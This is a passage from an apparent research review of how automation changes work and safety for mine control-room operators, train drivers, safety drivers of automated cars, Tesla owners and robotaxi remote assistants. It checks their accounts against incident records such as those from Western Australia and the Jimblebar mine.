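The proposal also threatened an informal arrangement. The operators often had to go into the mine to inspect or repair a machine, and colleagues watched their other machines while they were away. This worked well enough, but it might not if everyone already had several machines to watch. One operator said that with five things to do, leaving to deal with one would mean that "everything else is at risk". The operators were predicting the effects of a future workstation, so they may have been wrong about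 the details. But like the metro drivers in Helsinki, they were doing useful work that a designer could easily overlook.

### Isolation and mixed views of workload

Operators differ on how mentally demanding control-room work is. At an underground mine that began to automate its loaders in 2022, researchers interviewed ten people, including five control-room operators, and observed the work for three days. One operator thought the mental workload was about the same as when driving a loader. Another found it higher, because it was hard to concentrate after watching the screens for a long time. A third said that conditions underground had put extra pressure on drivers.

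These operators may all have been right about their own jobs, since some controlled one loader and others up to three. The Wi-Fi also failed so often during the visit that they could not work steadily, and waiting for a connection is tiring in a different way from handling constant calls. Five operators are too few to establish which experience is typical.

The control-room operators also felt isolated. The underground crew worked a different shift, and the operators seldom spoke to the people who drove the manual loaders. When the operators had driven loaders themselves, they could swap tasks and talk with the rest of the crew. Now they dealt mostly with supervisors, dispatchers and technicians. Some had lost interest in the weekly pre-shift meeting.

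Isolation is unpleasant and can also make the work less safe. Someone who goes underground to collect a loader needs to know what the control-room operator has been doing in that part of the mine. They may also have to put up barriers and reattach chains before leaving. At this mine, handovers between shifts were short and varied between operators, so important details could easily get lost.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard a related complaint at the mine with the automated ore train. After the control room moved to the surface, the operators had less contact with maintenance crews and understood less about how their decisions affected the need for repairs. They had probably picked up this knowledge through everyday conversation, which nobody would list as a task.

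### Too little to do in the train cab

Automation can also leave people with too little to do. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) examines the next grade of automation that European railways are preparing to introduce. Drivers on many lines now control the train themselves, with a protection system that can brake it. At the next grade, the train accelerates and brakes by itself between stations, while the driver stays in the cab to monitor it and take over if necessary.

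The researchers compared the tasks of drivers at the two grades, drawing on work on Sweden's Iron Ore Line. They concluded that drivers would mainly supervise the train, which would expose them to boredom, fatigue and a loss of skill. Bainbridge had described much the same problem in 1983. The study was a desk-based analysis of tasks and earlier research, so its conclusion is a prediction about these drivers, not a report of their experience.

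The same project also ran a simulation in the Netherlands in which traffic controllers and network controllers, who manage the movement of trains across the railway, worked with automated trains. Their workload increased because the information from the trains did not fit their existing software and procedures.

Automation that leaves a driver bored can make a controller busier, because a driver in a cab supervises one machine that seldom needs help, while people in a control centre deal with the occasional problems of many. Driverless haulage removed most of the quiet hours that made manual truck drivers drowsy, but it left a few people to handle the interruptions from a whole fleet.

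A railway would need different remedies for traffic controllers and drivers. Better software could relieve the controllers by matching the information from the trains to their procedures. But more reliable trains could make the drivers' job even duller, because they would have less reason to intervene. Giving drivers something useful to do, such as regular manual driving, might help more.

### Safer work with more rules

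*Autonomy for whom?*, a case study of driverless haulage at an open-pit mine, found both improvements and losses. The researchers, from Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, used balance theory, which considers how a job's tasks, technology, organisation and surroundings together affect a worker. Good features in one area can partly make up for bad features in another.

The driverless system made the work safer and more predictable. Operators had more varied tasks but more procedures to follow, and their work became more standardised and bureaucratic. They also had less social contact, which put them at risk of isolation. They remained essential for supervising and coordinating the system and for adapting when circumstances changed, though their roles depended more on how the company organised the work.

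Automation can make a job both more varied and more rule-bound. A truck driver does one main task all day but has some freedom in how to do it, such as when to slow down or how to take a bend. Someone who works with driverless trucks may do many different tasks, each with its own procedure, because a wrong step can release a truck or leave an area unlocked.

Such procedures can protect people. A worker about to board a stopped truck, for example, needs a rule about checking its lights. But the workers in Pascoe's interviews also faced situations that the design did not cover, and a procedure based on that design may not cover them either. A mine that adds rules therefore still needs people with the time and permission to question those rules.

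Erik Lund, a doctoral researcher also at Luleå, reached similar conclusions about work at a Swedish mine. Luleå University of Technology's *Humans remain crucial in industrial automation* (2026) reports Lund's finding that operators were becoming more central because they now had to monitor a whole system and intervene in it. Lund warned that the work could also become more rule-bound and less social. This is probably not independent support for the case study, because Lund may well have studied the same mine. *What happens to work when mining technology becomes autonomous?* describes how Lund followed the introduction of driverless haulage at an open-pit mine in northern Sweden.

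### Workers who prefer the new jobs

Many people like these jobs despite the difficulties. Most of the control-room operators Chirgwin interviewed said they liked their work. Some miners told Haight and Burgess-Limerick they were thrilled to be "so much more than just miners". The people who ran the automated ore train were at first reluctant to move to the surface, but they came to like the convenience, even though they spent more of the day sitting.

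Some haul-truck drivers may no longer be able to stay in their old jobs. The trade magazine MINE reports that more than 90% of Rio Tinto's trucks in the Pilbara region of Western Australia are autonomous. It describes a shift from blue-collar work to "grey-collar" jobs, which combine operational experience with digital skills.

A control room in a city can also attract people who do not want to fly to a remote mine for every block of shifts. Chirgwin was less sure that moving to the city benefited operators. They seemed to get better breaks there, but most crews were still short of staff. Many operators also commuted for more than 30 minutes after a 12-hour shift, usually by car, whereas those at the mine could reach their camp in a few minutes.

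The people in these jobs are a selected group of former truck drivers. One Chilean mine interviewed more than 200 employees for jobs with its driverless trucks, assessing their trust in automation, their interest in it and their willingness to retrain. It accepted 80, who were more likely than their colleagues to enjoy the work. Chirgwin also found that control-room operators with health or other problems often took leave or quit without reporting the problems, so interviews with current staff will miss some of the least satisfied.

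Companies generally told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that automation had caused no redundancies. Control-room operators told Chirgwin that many truck drivers had moved to other jobs or left the company. Both accounts can be true, since a driver who dislikes the new work may resign before being made redundant.

Liking the work can help hide its hazards. Chirgwin noticed that many of the longest-serving operators were high achievers who skipped breaks to get the best results and rarely complained of tiredness. Their managers had little reason to change a job that seemed to be going well.

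## Drivers who stand ready to correct an automated vehicle

The driver of an automated car has only one machine to watch, but it is moving through traffic and may need correcting within a second or two. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 14 metres every second. A mine's control-room operator divides attention among many machines, most of which can stop if something goes wrong.

A driver who supervises an automated vehicle has to predict what both the traffic and the vehicle will do. Taking over too late can result in a collision, but taking over too early interrupts a vehicle that might have handled the situation, and sudden braking can surprise the drivers behind. Once the driver has taken over, nobody can be sure what the vehicle would have done.

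Engineers grade automated driving in levels. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 system signals the driver to take over in situations it cannot handle. In such situations, a Level 4 system puts the vehicle into a safe state, for example by pulling over. When companies test Level 3 and 4 vehicles on public roads, someone usually still has to supervise them constantly.

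Three groups of drivers have described the hazards of these vehicles. Safety drivers are employees who supervise vehicles still in development and can report faults to the company. Private owners of cars with driver assistance have usually had no training in supervision, but they drive in a wide range of places. Professional truck and taxi drivers who have never used such a vehicle can only predict its hazards, though they know a great deal about the roads.

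### Interviews with 26 safety drivers

Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 current and former safety drivers in China between March and July 2022. Between them, the drivers had worked for eight companies, and they had driven for a living for an average of 6.8 years. Each remote interview lasted about an hour. Nine of the drivers had left the job, which may have made them freer to criticise it.

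The companies trained the drivers for weeks or months, first on proving grounds and then on city streets. One driver said about half of his group failed the exams. Even so, many drivers found the theory hard to apply and said they had learned the vehicle's limits mainly by trial and error. One needed about a year to get to know the car.

Almost all the drivers, 24 of the 26, said that supervising the vehicle took much more attention than driving it themselves. This does not necessarily contradict Bainbridge's argument that people cannot watch a reliable machine closely for long, because these vehicles were not very reliable, city traffic is rarely monotonous, and the drivers usually worked for no more than an hour at a time. Chu and colleagues also conceded that drivers might not have wanted to admit to lapses in attention.

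### Faults the engineers knew about and faults they did not

The drivers described several kinds of fault, and the engineers' knowledge of them varied:

| Fault | What the company or its engineers knew | What the driver had to do |
|---|---|---|
| The radar often missed low objects | The company had warned drivers about it | Spot the object and react in time |
| The vehicle drove slowly and stopped readily | Companies had chosen cautious software to avoid hitting things | Watch for cars that might run into the back |
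| New problems appeared after a software update | Engineers could describe the update only roughly and did not know when the car might malfunction | Find the problems in traffic |
| A repair had not worked | The engineer believed the fault was fixed | Test the repair on the vehicle |

The engineers already knew about the radar fault. One driver had been warned about it, but the warning did not help him much because it was hard to act on when an obstacle suddenly appeared. He said he remembered the lesson only after the car had startled him. A company that relies on drivers to deal with a known fault therefore needs to let them practise, preferably where a mistake would not hurt anyone.

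The cautious software braked whenever a situation was uncertain, which made the vehicle less likely to hit something in front but more likely to be hit from behind. One driver said novices sometimes failed to keep track of the traffic around them and were prone to such accidents. Some other road users added to the danger by stopping in front of the vehicle on purpose to see how it would react, and one driver thought people took revenge on his car for mistakes made by other cars in the fleet.

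Software updates produced the clearest examples of hazards that were new to the engineers. One driver said that after an update, the car had many strange problems and the engineers "didn't know what was going on". After the failed repair, a remote engineer told the driver that the car was fixed, and it then nearly hit an obstacle. Finding such faults was part of the drivers' job, but updates also made some of their knowledge of the car outdated, so they had to work out its new limits in traffic.

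### When to take over and who takes the blame

Companies gave drivers conflicting advice about when to take over. One told its drivers to take over as soon as anything felt wrong. Another wanted its drivers to wait, because an early takeover would keep engineers from seeing the vehicle's abnormal reaction. Waiting produces better data but puts the driver and everyone nearby at some risk.

The drivers said that in an emergency they ignored such advice and followed their instincts. Twenty-one of the 26 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the vehicle's decision might be correct. One said he would keep overruling the car even if it had often been right and he had been wrong. This preference is understandable, because a driver with a second to decide cannot check the software's reasoning, but it means that a takeover does not prove there was a fault.

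The drivers also had reason to worry about blame. Chinese traffic law held them responsible for violations the automated system caused. One said his company paid some compensation for a fine but could not restore the points on his licence, which he needed for any other driving job. Eight drivers said their companies would punish or even dismiss them over an accident, and two thirds thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly.

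Taking over made it harder to establish who was at fault. Some companies accepted responsibility if the automation was in control during a crash, but drivers tended to grab the wheel just before impact, which switched the automation off in most of the vehicles. The drivers said they would intervene anyway. One explained that he might share the blame if he took over but would have failed in his duty if he did not.

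### How safety drivers' reports reach engineers

A safety driver's knowledge could reach the engineers in three ways. The vehicle recorded each takeover, and the development team analysed the records. On some trips an engineer rode along and could talk to the driver. Drivers could also report problems themselves.

A takeover record can show when the driver braked but may not show what the driver had noticed, which an engineer in the car can ask about. Several drivers said they had learned most of what they knew about the technology from talking with engineers on board, and one tried to stay on good terms with those who were willing to explain things. But many trips had no engineer on board, and the developers did not have to take part in road tests.

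The drivers' reports had mixed results. One driver described the satisfaction of seeing a problem disappear a few days after reporting it. Another had repeatedly reported that the car misbehaved at a particular intersection, but nothing changed, and he concluded that the company did not want to pay attention to him. The engineers may have had other reasons, such as a fault that was difficult to fix, but nobody seems to have told him. They may also have found the first driver's problem in their own data. Chu and colleagues did not interview engineers, so they could not check either account.

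Drivers did not report everything they noticed. One driver kept his guesses about faults to himself until he was certain, because he was not an engineer and might be wrong. Another was afraid to ask his manager simple questions in case he seemed incompetent. Drivers also tended to suspect the radar or cameras first, since they could see the hardware but not the software. A company would probably learn more if it asked drivers to report what the car did and left the diagnosis to engineers.

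Drivers who cope well with a fault can also hide it. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) cites researcher Jack Stilgoe's argument that people's workarounds can conceal design flaws from manufacturers and regulators. With safety drivers, takeover records reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because a driver who brakes early every time the car approaches a difficult junction leaves no record of what the car would have done there.

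### Injuries inside robotaxi test vehicles

Safety drivers in the United States have been hurt without any collision. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports on workplace-safety data that the news site TechCrunch obtained from the federal government. The data cover test drivers for the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025. Sudden braking and swerving caused whiplash, sprains and other injuries. One Waymo vehicle braked so hard for children in its path that the driver needed 175 days off work. In another, the steering wheel spun and bent the driver's hand until he heard a crack.

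Richman puts the total at 24 or more injuries. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), attributes 16 injuries to Waymo's driving contractor and up to eight to Zoox, which would make 24 the maximum. *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the number rose as the companies tested in new cities and drove more miles. The rise is therefore not evidence that the vehicles became more dangerous per mile.

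In May 2024 the US road safety regulator began investigating Zoox after two of its test vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into them. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct the braking, and the regulator later closed the investigation, satisfied that a software update had solved the problem. But Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their vehicles were still braking too hard in July 2026, typically after detecting something that was not there.

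The drivers and the regulator may have been judging different risks. The regulator was investigating crashes with road users behind the vehicle, but braking can injure the person inside even on an empty road. The update may also have worked, and a later software version may have brought the problem back. Comparing the number of hard stops under each software version with the drivers' injury reports could help settle this.

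Working conditions may also affect whether safety drivers react in time. Javier Medrano, a former Tesla manager who oversaw tests of the company's driving software in Houston, claimed there were "severe, systemic safety oversight defects" (Richman, 2026, *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*). His lawsuit alleges that understaffing forced overworked operators to run unsafe tests around the clock (Kenney, 2026, *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'*). These are a dismissed employee's allegations, but long shifts would be a serious weakness in a job that the Chinese companies divided into periods of about an hour.

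### What Tesla owners expected of their cars

Sina Nordhoff, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, conducted the largest set of interviews with private owners. She interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's Autopilot, which was mainly for highways, or an early version of its Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also handled city streets. Both were Level 2 systems. Tesla warned users of the early FSD version that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

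Nordhoff found the owners through Tesla groups on social media and by referral, so they were probably more enthusiastic about the technology than most drivers. Tesla had also used safety scores to choose who could try the FSD software. The video interviews lasted 78 minutes on average.

In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 99 of the interviews, leaving out four in German. They searched by keyword for passages about four safety features, then compared each description with Tesla's account of how the feature should work. They also judged whether the driver felt safe and trusted the feature.

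Blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping met both standards in more than 80% of the passages about them. Drivers said that lane keeping made long trips less tiring, and one who had no peripheral vision on the right side relied on the blind-spot display. Automatic emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. Some drivers credited them with preventing crashes, but others reported three kinds of problem:

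- **The car reacted to nothing.** It braked or sounded a collision warning when there was no obstacle, often on roads with oncoming traffic. Drivers call this "phantom braking".
- **The car missed something.** One driver took over to avoid a piece of wood on a highway, believing that the car would have driven over it.
- **The car worked as specified but felt unsafe.** It passed too close to parked vehicles, or braked for a turning car about 200 metres away that had plenty of time to clear the road.

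The piece of wood shows why takeovers are difficult to rely on as evidence. The driver was probably right, but he could not have checked whether he was without risking a crash.

Tesla clearly knew about some of these hazards, because its manual said that rain or obscured lane markings could interfere with the system. Drivers still felt unsafe in those conditions. But a test against Tesla's specification would have found no fault with the car that passed too close to parked vehicles, because it stayed in its lane. Designers can learn from drivers' complaints that the specification itself needs review, although a driver's discomfort does not prove that the gap was dangerous.

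*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same interviews, considered whether the car had done what the driver wanted. It found 26 passages in which drivers felt safe about the car's braking. In seven, the car had not braked as the driver wanted. Some of these drivers felt safe because they expected to correct it quickly. One kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time in case the car braked suddenly.

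This confidence may be misplaced. The 2025 paper cites a study in which 78% of drivers could not override phantom braking. A driver who has often corrected the car in easy conditions may not know how hard doing so would be in an emergency.

### Whether the owners had meaningful control

In the 2025 reanalysis, Suryana and colleagues examined whether Tesla's systems were under "meaningful human control", an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant expectations of the people involved, which in this study were the safety expectations of drivers and the manufacturer. The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for what it does. Suryana and colleagues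 took this person to be the driver, because Tesla assigns responsibility to drivers.

They concluded that the systems did not fully meet either condition. The phantom braking and missed obstacles were evidence against tracking. The evidence on tracing was more mixed, because drivers generally knew the rules and accepted responsibility but did not always act accordingly. Thirty-nine mentioned driving with both hands on the wheel, and 13 mentioned driving with only one. Some rested a hand on the wheel just heavily enough to prevent a warning, or jiggled the wheel when a warning appeared.

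Attention depended on how much drivers trusted the car. Many were very alert when using FSD on city streets, where they expected mistakes, but relaxed with Autopilot on a quiet highway. One said that the longer he used the system, the less attention he paid on familiar roads. Others thought automation made them more attentive, since they no longer had to think about staying in the lane and could look further ahead.

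Suryana and colleagues argued that making drivers responsible is not enough and that the car must also help them stay engaged. The drivers' accounts support this, because they had accepted the responsibility and some still looked at the scenery. A hand on the wheel is also weak evidence of where the driver is looking.

The verdict is limited because the interviews were not designed to test meaningful control, and the researchers had no recordings of the cars' behaviour or the drivers' attention. The counts show only how many people mentioned a habit, not how common it was. The result also applies only to Tesla's systems at the time, although drivers of other cars that usually drive well could feel the same temptation to relax.

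Tesla's software and the way drivers use it have changed since these interviews. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog post critical of the company, notes that city driving grew from 36% of the miles in Tesla's November 2025 safety report to 42% in its October 2026 report. The interviewed drivers were most watchful in cities because they expected mistakes there. If the newer software makes fewer visible mistakes, owners may now relax on city streets as they once did on highways.

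### What professional drivers expected

To find out whether drivers agreed with experts about automation, Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues (2021) interviewed four truck drivers and five Uber or Lyft drivers in the United States between December 2019 and March 2020. *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* compares their answers with five claims from an earlier study of experts in government, trade unions, law, industry and universities.

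The drivers broadly agreed with the experts that automation would change transport greatly and that employers should be open about it. The drivers' answers about retraining and about who should deal with the consequences showed no clear pattern. The two groups disagreed mainly over the claim that, because driving jobs were unsatisfying and potentially unhealthy, losing them could be a good thing if other work was available.

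Dubljević and colleagues report that no driver accepted this. That seems too strong, since one Uber driver called full-time driving "an unimaginable hell" for someone with no other income. But the truck drivers did enjoy their work and worried about losing it. A union for Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta has since said that Waymo's robotaxis are pushing down pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*).

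The drivers also named physical hazards. One truck driver asked what the computer would do if the truck ahead burst a tyre and scattered debris. Another doubted that automated trucks could cope with white-outs in Colorado or Wyoming. An Uber driver thought pedestrians might not realise that a car had no driver, and expected the cars to have more trouble in old cities with irregular streets than on the sunny grid of Scottsdale, Arizona, where Waymo was testing.

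These predictions were sensible, and the Tesla owner with the piece of wood later described something much like the burst tyre. Engineers already knew, however, that snow and debris are difficult. The drivers could have contributed more by describing how often these hazards occur on their routes and which early signs they look for, but the interviews did not cover this.

Their comments about passengers may have been less obvious to engineers. A driver can step in or call the police if one passenger threatens another. Robotaxi companies have since had a milder problem with passengers who fall asleep, which Carlson and Lung (2026) report in *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls*. Taxi drivers, like the metro drivers in Helsinki, do more than control the vehicle, and would normally just wake the passenger.

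Many of the nine truck drivers feared that they would not be heard, as did many of the Chinese safety drivers. One truck driver complained that people who had "never been in the truck" were making the rules. The safety drivers could report to engineers, but the truck drivers had no obvious way to tell the designers of automated trucks what they knew.

### Remote assistants

Almost all the drivers in the 2021 study thought widespread automation was at least ten years away. For taxis, it has come sooner in some places. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures of about 8,000 commercial robotaxis worldwide in 2025. By March 2026, people in more than 20 cities could pay for a ride with no safety driver.

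Some of the safety driver's work has moved to remote assistants, who help vehicles that cannot continue by themselves. Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, recalls a *New York Times* investigation of such staff at Waymo, Zoox and Cruise. Cruise had 1.5 workers for each taxi, who stepped in every few kilometres. Motorhead counted five interventions by Tesla's remote operators in the latest federal crash reports, a figure that excludes any help on trips without a crash.

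Remote assistants don't risk whiplash, but they lose the feel of the vehicle and depend on its cameras. They may also have to help several vehicles at once. Guillaud describes robotaxis blocking traffic in San Francisco during a blackout in December 2025 and again on 4 July 2026, when fireworks disrupted the vehicles and traffic jams drained many of their batteries. A safety driver in each car could have moved it out of the way. As in a mine's control room, a single event can leave many vehicles needing help at the same time.

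*Introducing ROADS* (2025) describes an experiment in which one person remotely guides one to four automated vehicles through road works. The designers know that road works can exceed the vehicle's abilities and plan to leave them to a person. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) looks for difficulties in remote driving while a safety driver is available to intervene. It argues that remote driving should not go on the market until it no longer needs a safety driver to intervene.

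Alerts that people can feel may help them monitor automated vehicles from a distance. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people watched automated ground and aerial vehicles for rare hazards. On questionnaires, they rated their situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next) higher with these alerts, with or without a visual signal, than with visual alerts alone, and they reported no added workload. These ratings do not show whether people reacted sooner.

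Most of this evidence concerns how often remote assistants step in or how well people perform in experiments. It would be worth collecting remote assistants' accounts of the hazards they notice, because assistants see the same kinds of failure across a fleet. A safety driver may meet a difficult junction once a day, while a remote assistant might see ten vehicles get stuck there in one shift.

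## Whether incident records and skill tests support what operators say

Operators' accounts are a poor guide to how common a hazard is, because people remember frightening events better than uneventful trips, and no single driver sees a whole fleet. Incident records and skill tests can help, but they also have weaknesses. For example, an event gets into the records only if someone notices it, reports it and chooses a category for it.

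### Sixty-one incidents in Western Australia

Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched the Western Australian regulator's incident summaries from January 2010 to May 2021 and found 61 that involved automated equipment. Eight concerned drills and 53 concerned driverless haul trucks. The most common types of truck incident were:

- a vehicle with a driver entering the truck's path (18 incidents, seven of which ended in a collision)
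- the truck losing traction on a wet road (10 incidents, two of which ended in a collision with another driverless truck)
- a mechanical or electrical fault (10 incidents).

The database supports two important complaints from miners, that roads were slippery and that trucks turned up where nobody expected them. In at least four of the incidents, a driver was looking at an in-cab screen or had just relied on one.

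The categories can hide how hazards combine. In March 2016, a water-cart driver wetting part of a pit saw a driverless truck on the screen and judged there was enough room to manoeuvre. The truck braked, its wheels locked and the two vehicles collided. The wet road may well have contributed, even though this looks like a case of a vehicle entering a truck's path.

The database also records an incident where automation may have prevented an injury. In January 2018, lightning struck an empty driverless truck on a ramp, and an exploding tyre damaged the cab. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest that the strike could have been much more serious with a driver aboard.

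### What the counts leave out

Ten slides in about 11 years can't be converted into a rate per truck hour, because the summaries don't give the hours the trucks ran. The rate would be two per million hours if they ran 5 million hours, but 0.5 if they ran 20 million. The fleet was also growing, and Pascoe and colleagues put it at more than 350 trucks in the Pilbara region by 2019, so the number of incidents per year could have risen even if each truck had become safer. To find out whether driverless trucks slide more often than manual ones, a researcher would also need the slides and hours of manual trucks.

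Companies have to report only some incidents to the regulator. Pascoe and colleagues attributed 116 driverless-truck incidents at the Jimblebar mine alone, between the financial years 2014 and 2018, to wet and slippery roads. The ten slides in the regulator's records are therefore probably a small fraction of those that happened, and presumably the more serious ones.

A company's own records can be incomplete too. When Pascoe and colleagues first searched the mine's database for health and safety incidents, they did not find some truck incidents they already knew about. Many driverless-truck incidents appeared only after they included events that staff had filed under "financial" impacts. That label is understandable when an empty truck slides into a bank of earth, which costs money and hurts nobody, but the same slide could kill someone in a pickup. Counting only safety incidents would have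 made the driverless trucks look safer than they were.

### Rates from Rio Tinto and BHP

Rio Tinto reported about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours driven at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its manual ones, a tenfold difference.

The two groups of sites may differ in other ways. Haight and Burgess-Limerick note that most of the autonomous sites are in Australia, while many of the manual ones are elsewhere. The Australian sites might have wider roads, less rain or different rules about what counts as a near miss. Companies may also choose to automate the mines best suited to driverless trucks. These differences seem unlikely to explain the whole tenfold gap, but nobody knows how much they account for.

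BHP told investors that there were 75% fewer collision incidents with Jimblebar's driverless trucks than at BHP mines without them. This also compares different mines. BHP reported that events with the potential to kill someone fell by 65% across its Western Australian iron ore division between the 2018 and 2022 financial years. It credited this partly to driverless trucks, but it was also fitting other vehicles with anti-collision equipment at the time.

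The companies stand to gain from these results, but there is good reason to expect fewer collisions. The control system gives each driverless truck exclusive use of a stretch of road, so right of way between two of them is never in doubt. At Jimblebar, manual trucks failed to give way to a vehicle with priority in 74 incidents, and Pascoe and colleagues found that such breaches between haul trucks fell to zero with automation. The companies' collision and near-miss figures do not test what operators said about slides with no other vehicle nearby.

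### Conflicting figures for Jimblebar

The Jimblebar mine should allow a fairer comparison, because both manual and driverless trucks worked there, but its published figures seem to disagree. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that the mine's rate of truck incidents fell from 590 per million hours in the 2014 financial year to 51 in 2018, a drop of more than 90%. They took these figures from Pascoe and colleagues' study of 998 incidents, but its abstract gives average rates of 968 for manual trucks and 866 for driverless ones, a difference of only 11%.

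The fall from 590 to 51 is the change from the first year to the last for all trucks combined, while 968 and 866 are averages for each kind of truck over the whole period. A mine could therefore improve greatly over several years even if its manual and driverless trucks had similar averages.

This does not fully explain the difference, because the yearly rates and the averages are incompatible. The paper gives yearly rates of 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51, but an overall average of 921. An average over the whole period cannot be higher than the highest yearly rate, however the hours were divided among the years. Pascoe and colleagues must have made an error or used different hours for the two calculations.

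The averages seem more reliable because they fit the paper's other figures. Manual trucks had 566 incidents at a rate of 968 per million hours, which works out to about 585,000 hours of driving. Driverless trucks had 432 incidents, which at their own rate works out to about 499,000 hours. The total is about 1.08 million hours, which is consistent with the paper's figure of more than a million.

The yearly figures are also odd. The rate rose in the second year, and most of the later fall came in a single year, when the rate dropped from 540 to 51. The trucks may have improved, and they were certainly driving more hours, but a change in how the mine recorded incidents could also have produced the drop. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also cite the fall of more than 90%, but they take it from the same study, so it isn't separate support.

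Even the 11% difference between the two kinds of truck may be due to chance. If incidents were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 12. Incidents also tend to cluster, since one rainstorm can make several trucks slide, which makes chance differences more likely. The study is therefore weak evidence that driverless trucks had fewer incidents overall, but much better evidence about which kinds of incidents they had.

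### A smaller total with a larger share of slides

A hazard can account for a larger share of incidents even as it becomes less frequent. Pascoe and colleagues' counts for road conditions illustrate how. The hourly rates for road conditions below are each truck type's overall rate multiplied by the share of its incidents that involved road conditions.

| | Manual trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
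| All incidents | 566 | 432 |
| All incidents per million hours | 968 | 866 |
| Incidents due to road conditions | 32 | 116 |
| Road conditions as a share of all incidents | 5.7% | 26.9% |
| Road-condition incidents per million hours | 55 | 233 |

At Jimblebar, road conditions caused a larger share of incidents with driverless trucks than with manual ones, and about four times as many per hour. A larger share does not by itself show a higher rate. Rio Tinto's near misses appear to have fallen tenfold. If Jimblebar's overall incident rate had fallen as much, from 968 to about 97 per million hours, and road conditions had still caused 26.9% of incidents, they would have caused about 26 per million hours, less than half the manual rate of 55.

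At this imaginary mine, a control-room operator who said slippery roads had become the main problem and a manager who said they caused fewer incidents than before could both be right. With these shares, the hourly rate of road-condition incidents would stay the same only if the overall incident rate fell by about 79%.

The fourfold increase at Jimblebar may be too high, because the control system can detect when a driverless truck leaves its lane, whereas a driver who slid a little and recovered might not have reported it. However, the count for manually driven trucks includes rough roads as well as slippery ones, which would make the increase look smaller. Driverless trucks probably did slide more often at this mine, at least until 2018, though Haight and Burgess-Limerick were right that nobody knows whether they do in general. The increase is the best numerical support for what operators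 said about wet roads.

### Other complaints checked against the same records

The Jimblebar records strongly support the bulldozer drivers who said trucks took them by surprise. Clean-up machines working around the excavators were the main hazard in 66 incidents involving driverless trucks, compared with three involving manual trucks.

Lost communications, a hazard the manual trucks did not have, caused 38 incidents. Pascoe and colleagues explain that a driverless truck often leaves its lane when it stops after losing the network.

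Mistakes in locking an area against trucks accounted for six of the 432 incidents. Operators were right that people forget to lock areas, but these mistakes were rare compared with slides. Six is still worrying, because the lock protects people working on the ground.

In another 31 incidents, people did not follow the procedure for a task in the automated system. For example, a red light at the crusher means a truck must not tip its load. Drivers of manual trucks sometimes tipped on red because they were distracted or forgot to look. When a driverless truck failed to complete its task, control-room staff had to tip its load remotely, and they sometimes did so on red because they had not checked the light.

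The records cannot confirm or refute the control-room operators' complaints about workload. Pascoe and colleagues sorted the incidents by hazards such as wet roads and lost communications, but had no category for an overloaded or tired control-room operator. If such an operator was slow to set a lower speed after rain, the resulting slide would probably count as a road-condition incident.

The incident study is also not fully independent of what workers said. The researchers assigned the categories themselves after reading each description, and Pascoe interviewed workers at a mine with driverless trucks. *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), a doctoral thesis supervised by Pascoe's two co-authors, compared the causes of incidents with mineworkers' experiences. That comparison is a good way to test operators' accounts, but a researcher who has heard workers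 complain about wet roads may be quicker to see a wet road as the cause. To check for this bias, someone who had not heard the interviews could categorize a sample of the incidents.

### Injuries and deaths

Automation reduced injuries at Jimblebar much more clearly than it reduced incidents. Drivers of manual trucks had 136 injuries, or about 233 per million truck hours. Many were back, neck or shoulder injuries, caused for instance by an excavator dropping a heavy load into the truck. Driverless trucks were involved in three injuries, or about six per million hours.

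All three incidents happened to people doing work that automation had either left for people or created. One person hurt a shoulder while lifting a refuelling hose into place. Another was injured when a truck's retarder, a device that slows it down, came on suddenly during a test. The third put a hand into a spinning laser scanner that looked still.

The difference matters most in a serious crash. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267* describes how a driver lost control of a fully loaded truck on a long ramp in August 2018, crashed into a bank of earth and died. Three months earlier, a driverless truck in the same state had slid, rolled over and landed on its cab, with nobody inside.

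Injury figures can therefore improve a great deal even if trucks slide more often. The benefit goes mainly to the people who used to drive the trucks. Workers still nearby in water carts and pickups depend on the trucks staying in their lanes, so their risk could rise while total injuries fall. To find out, a mine would have to count injuries and near misses separately for these workers and divide them by the hours they spend near the trucks.

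### Evidence since 2021

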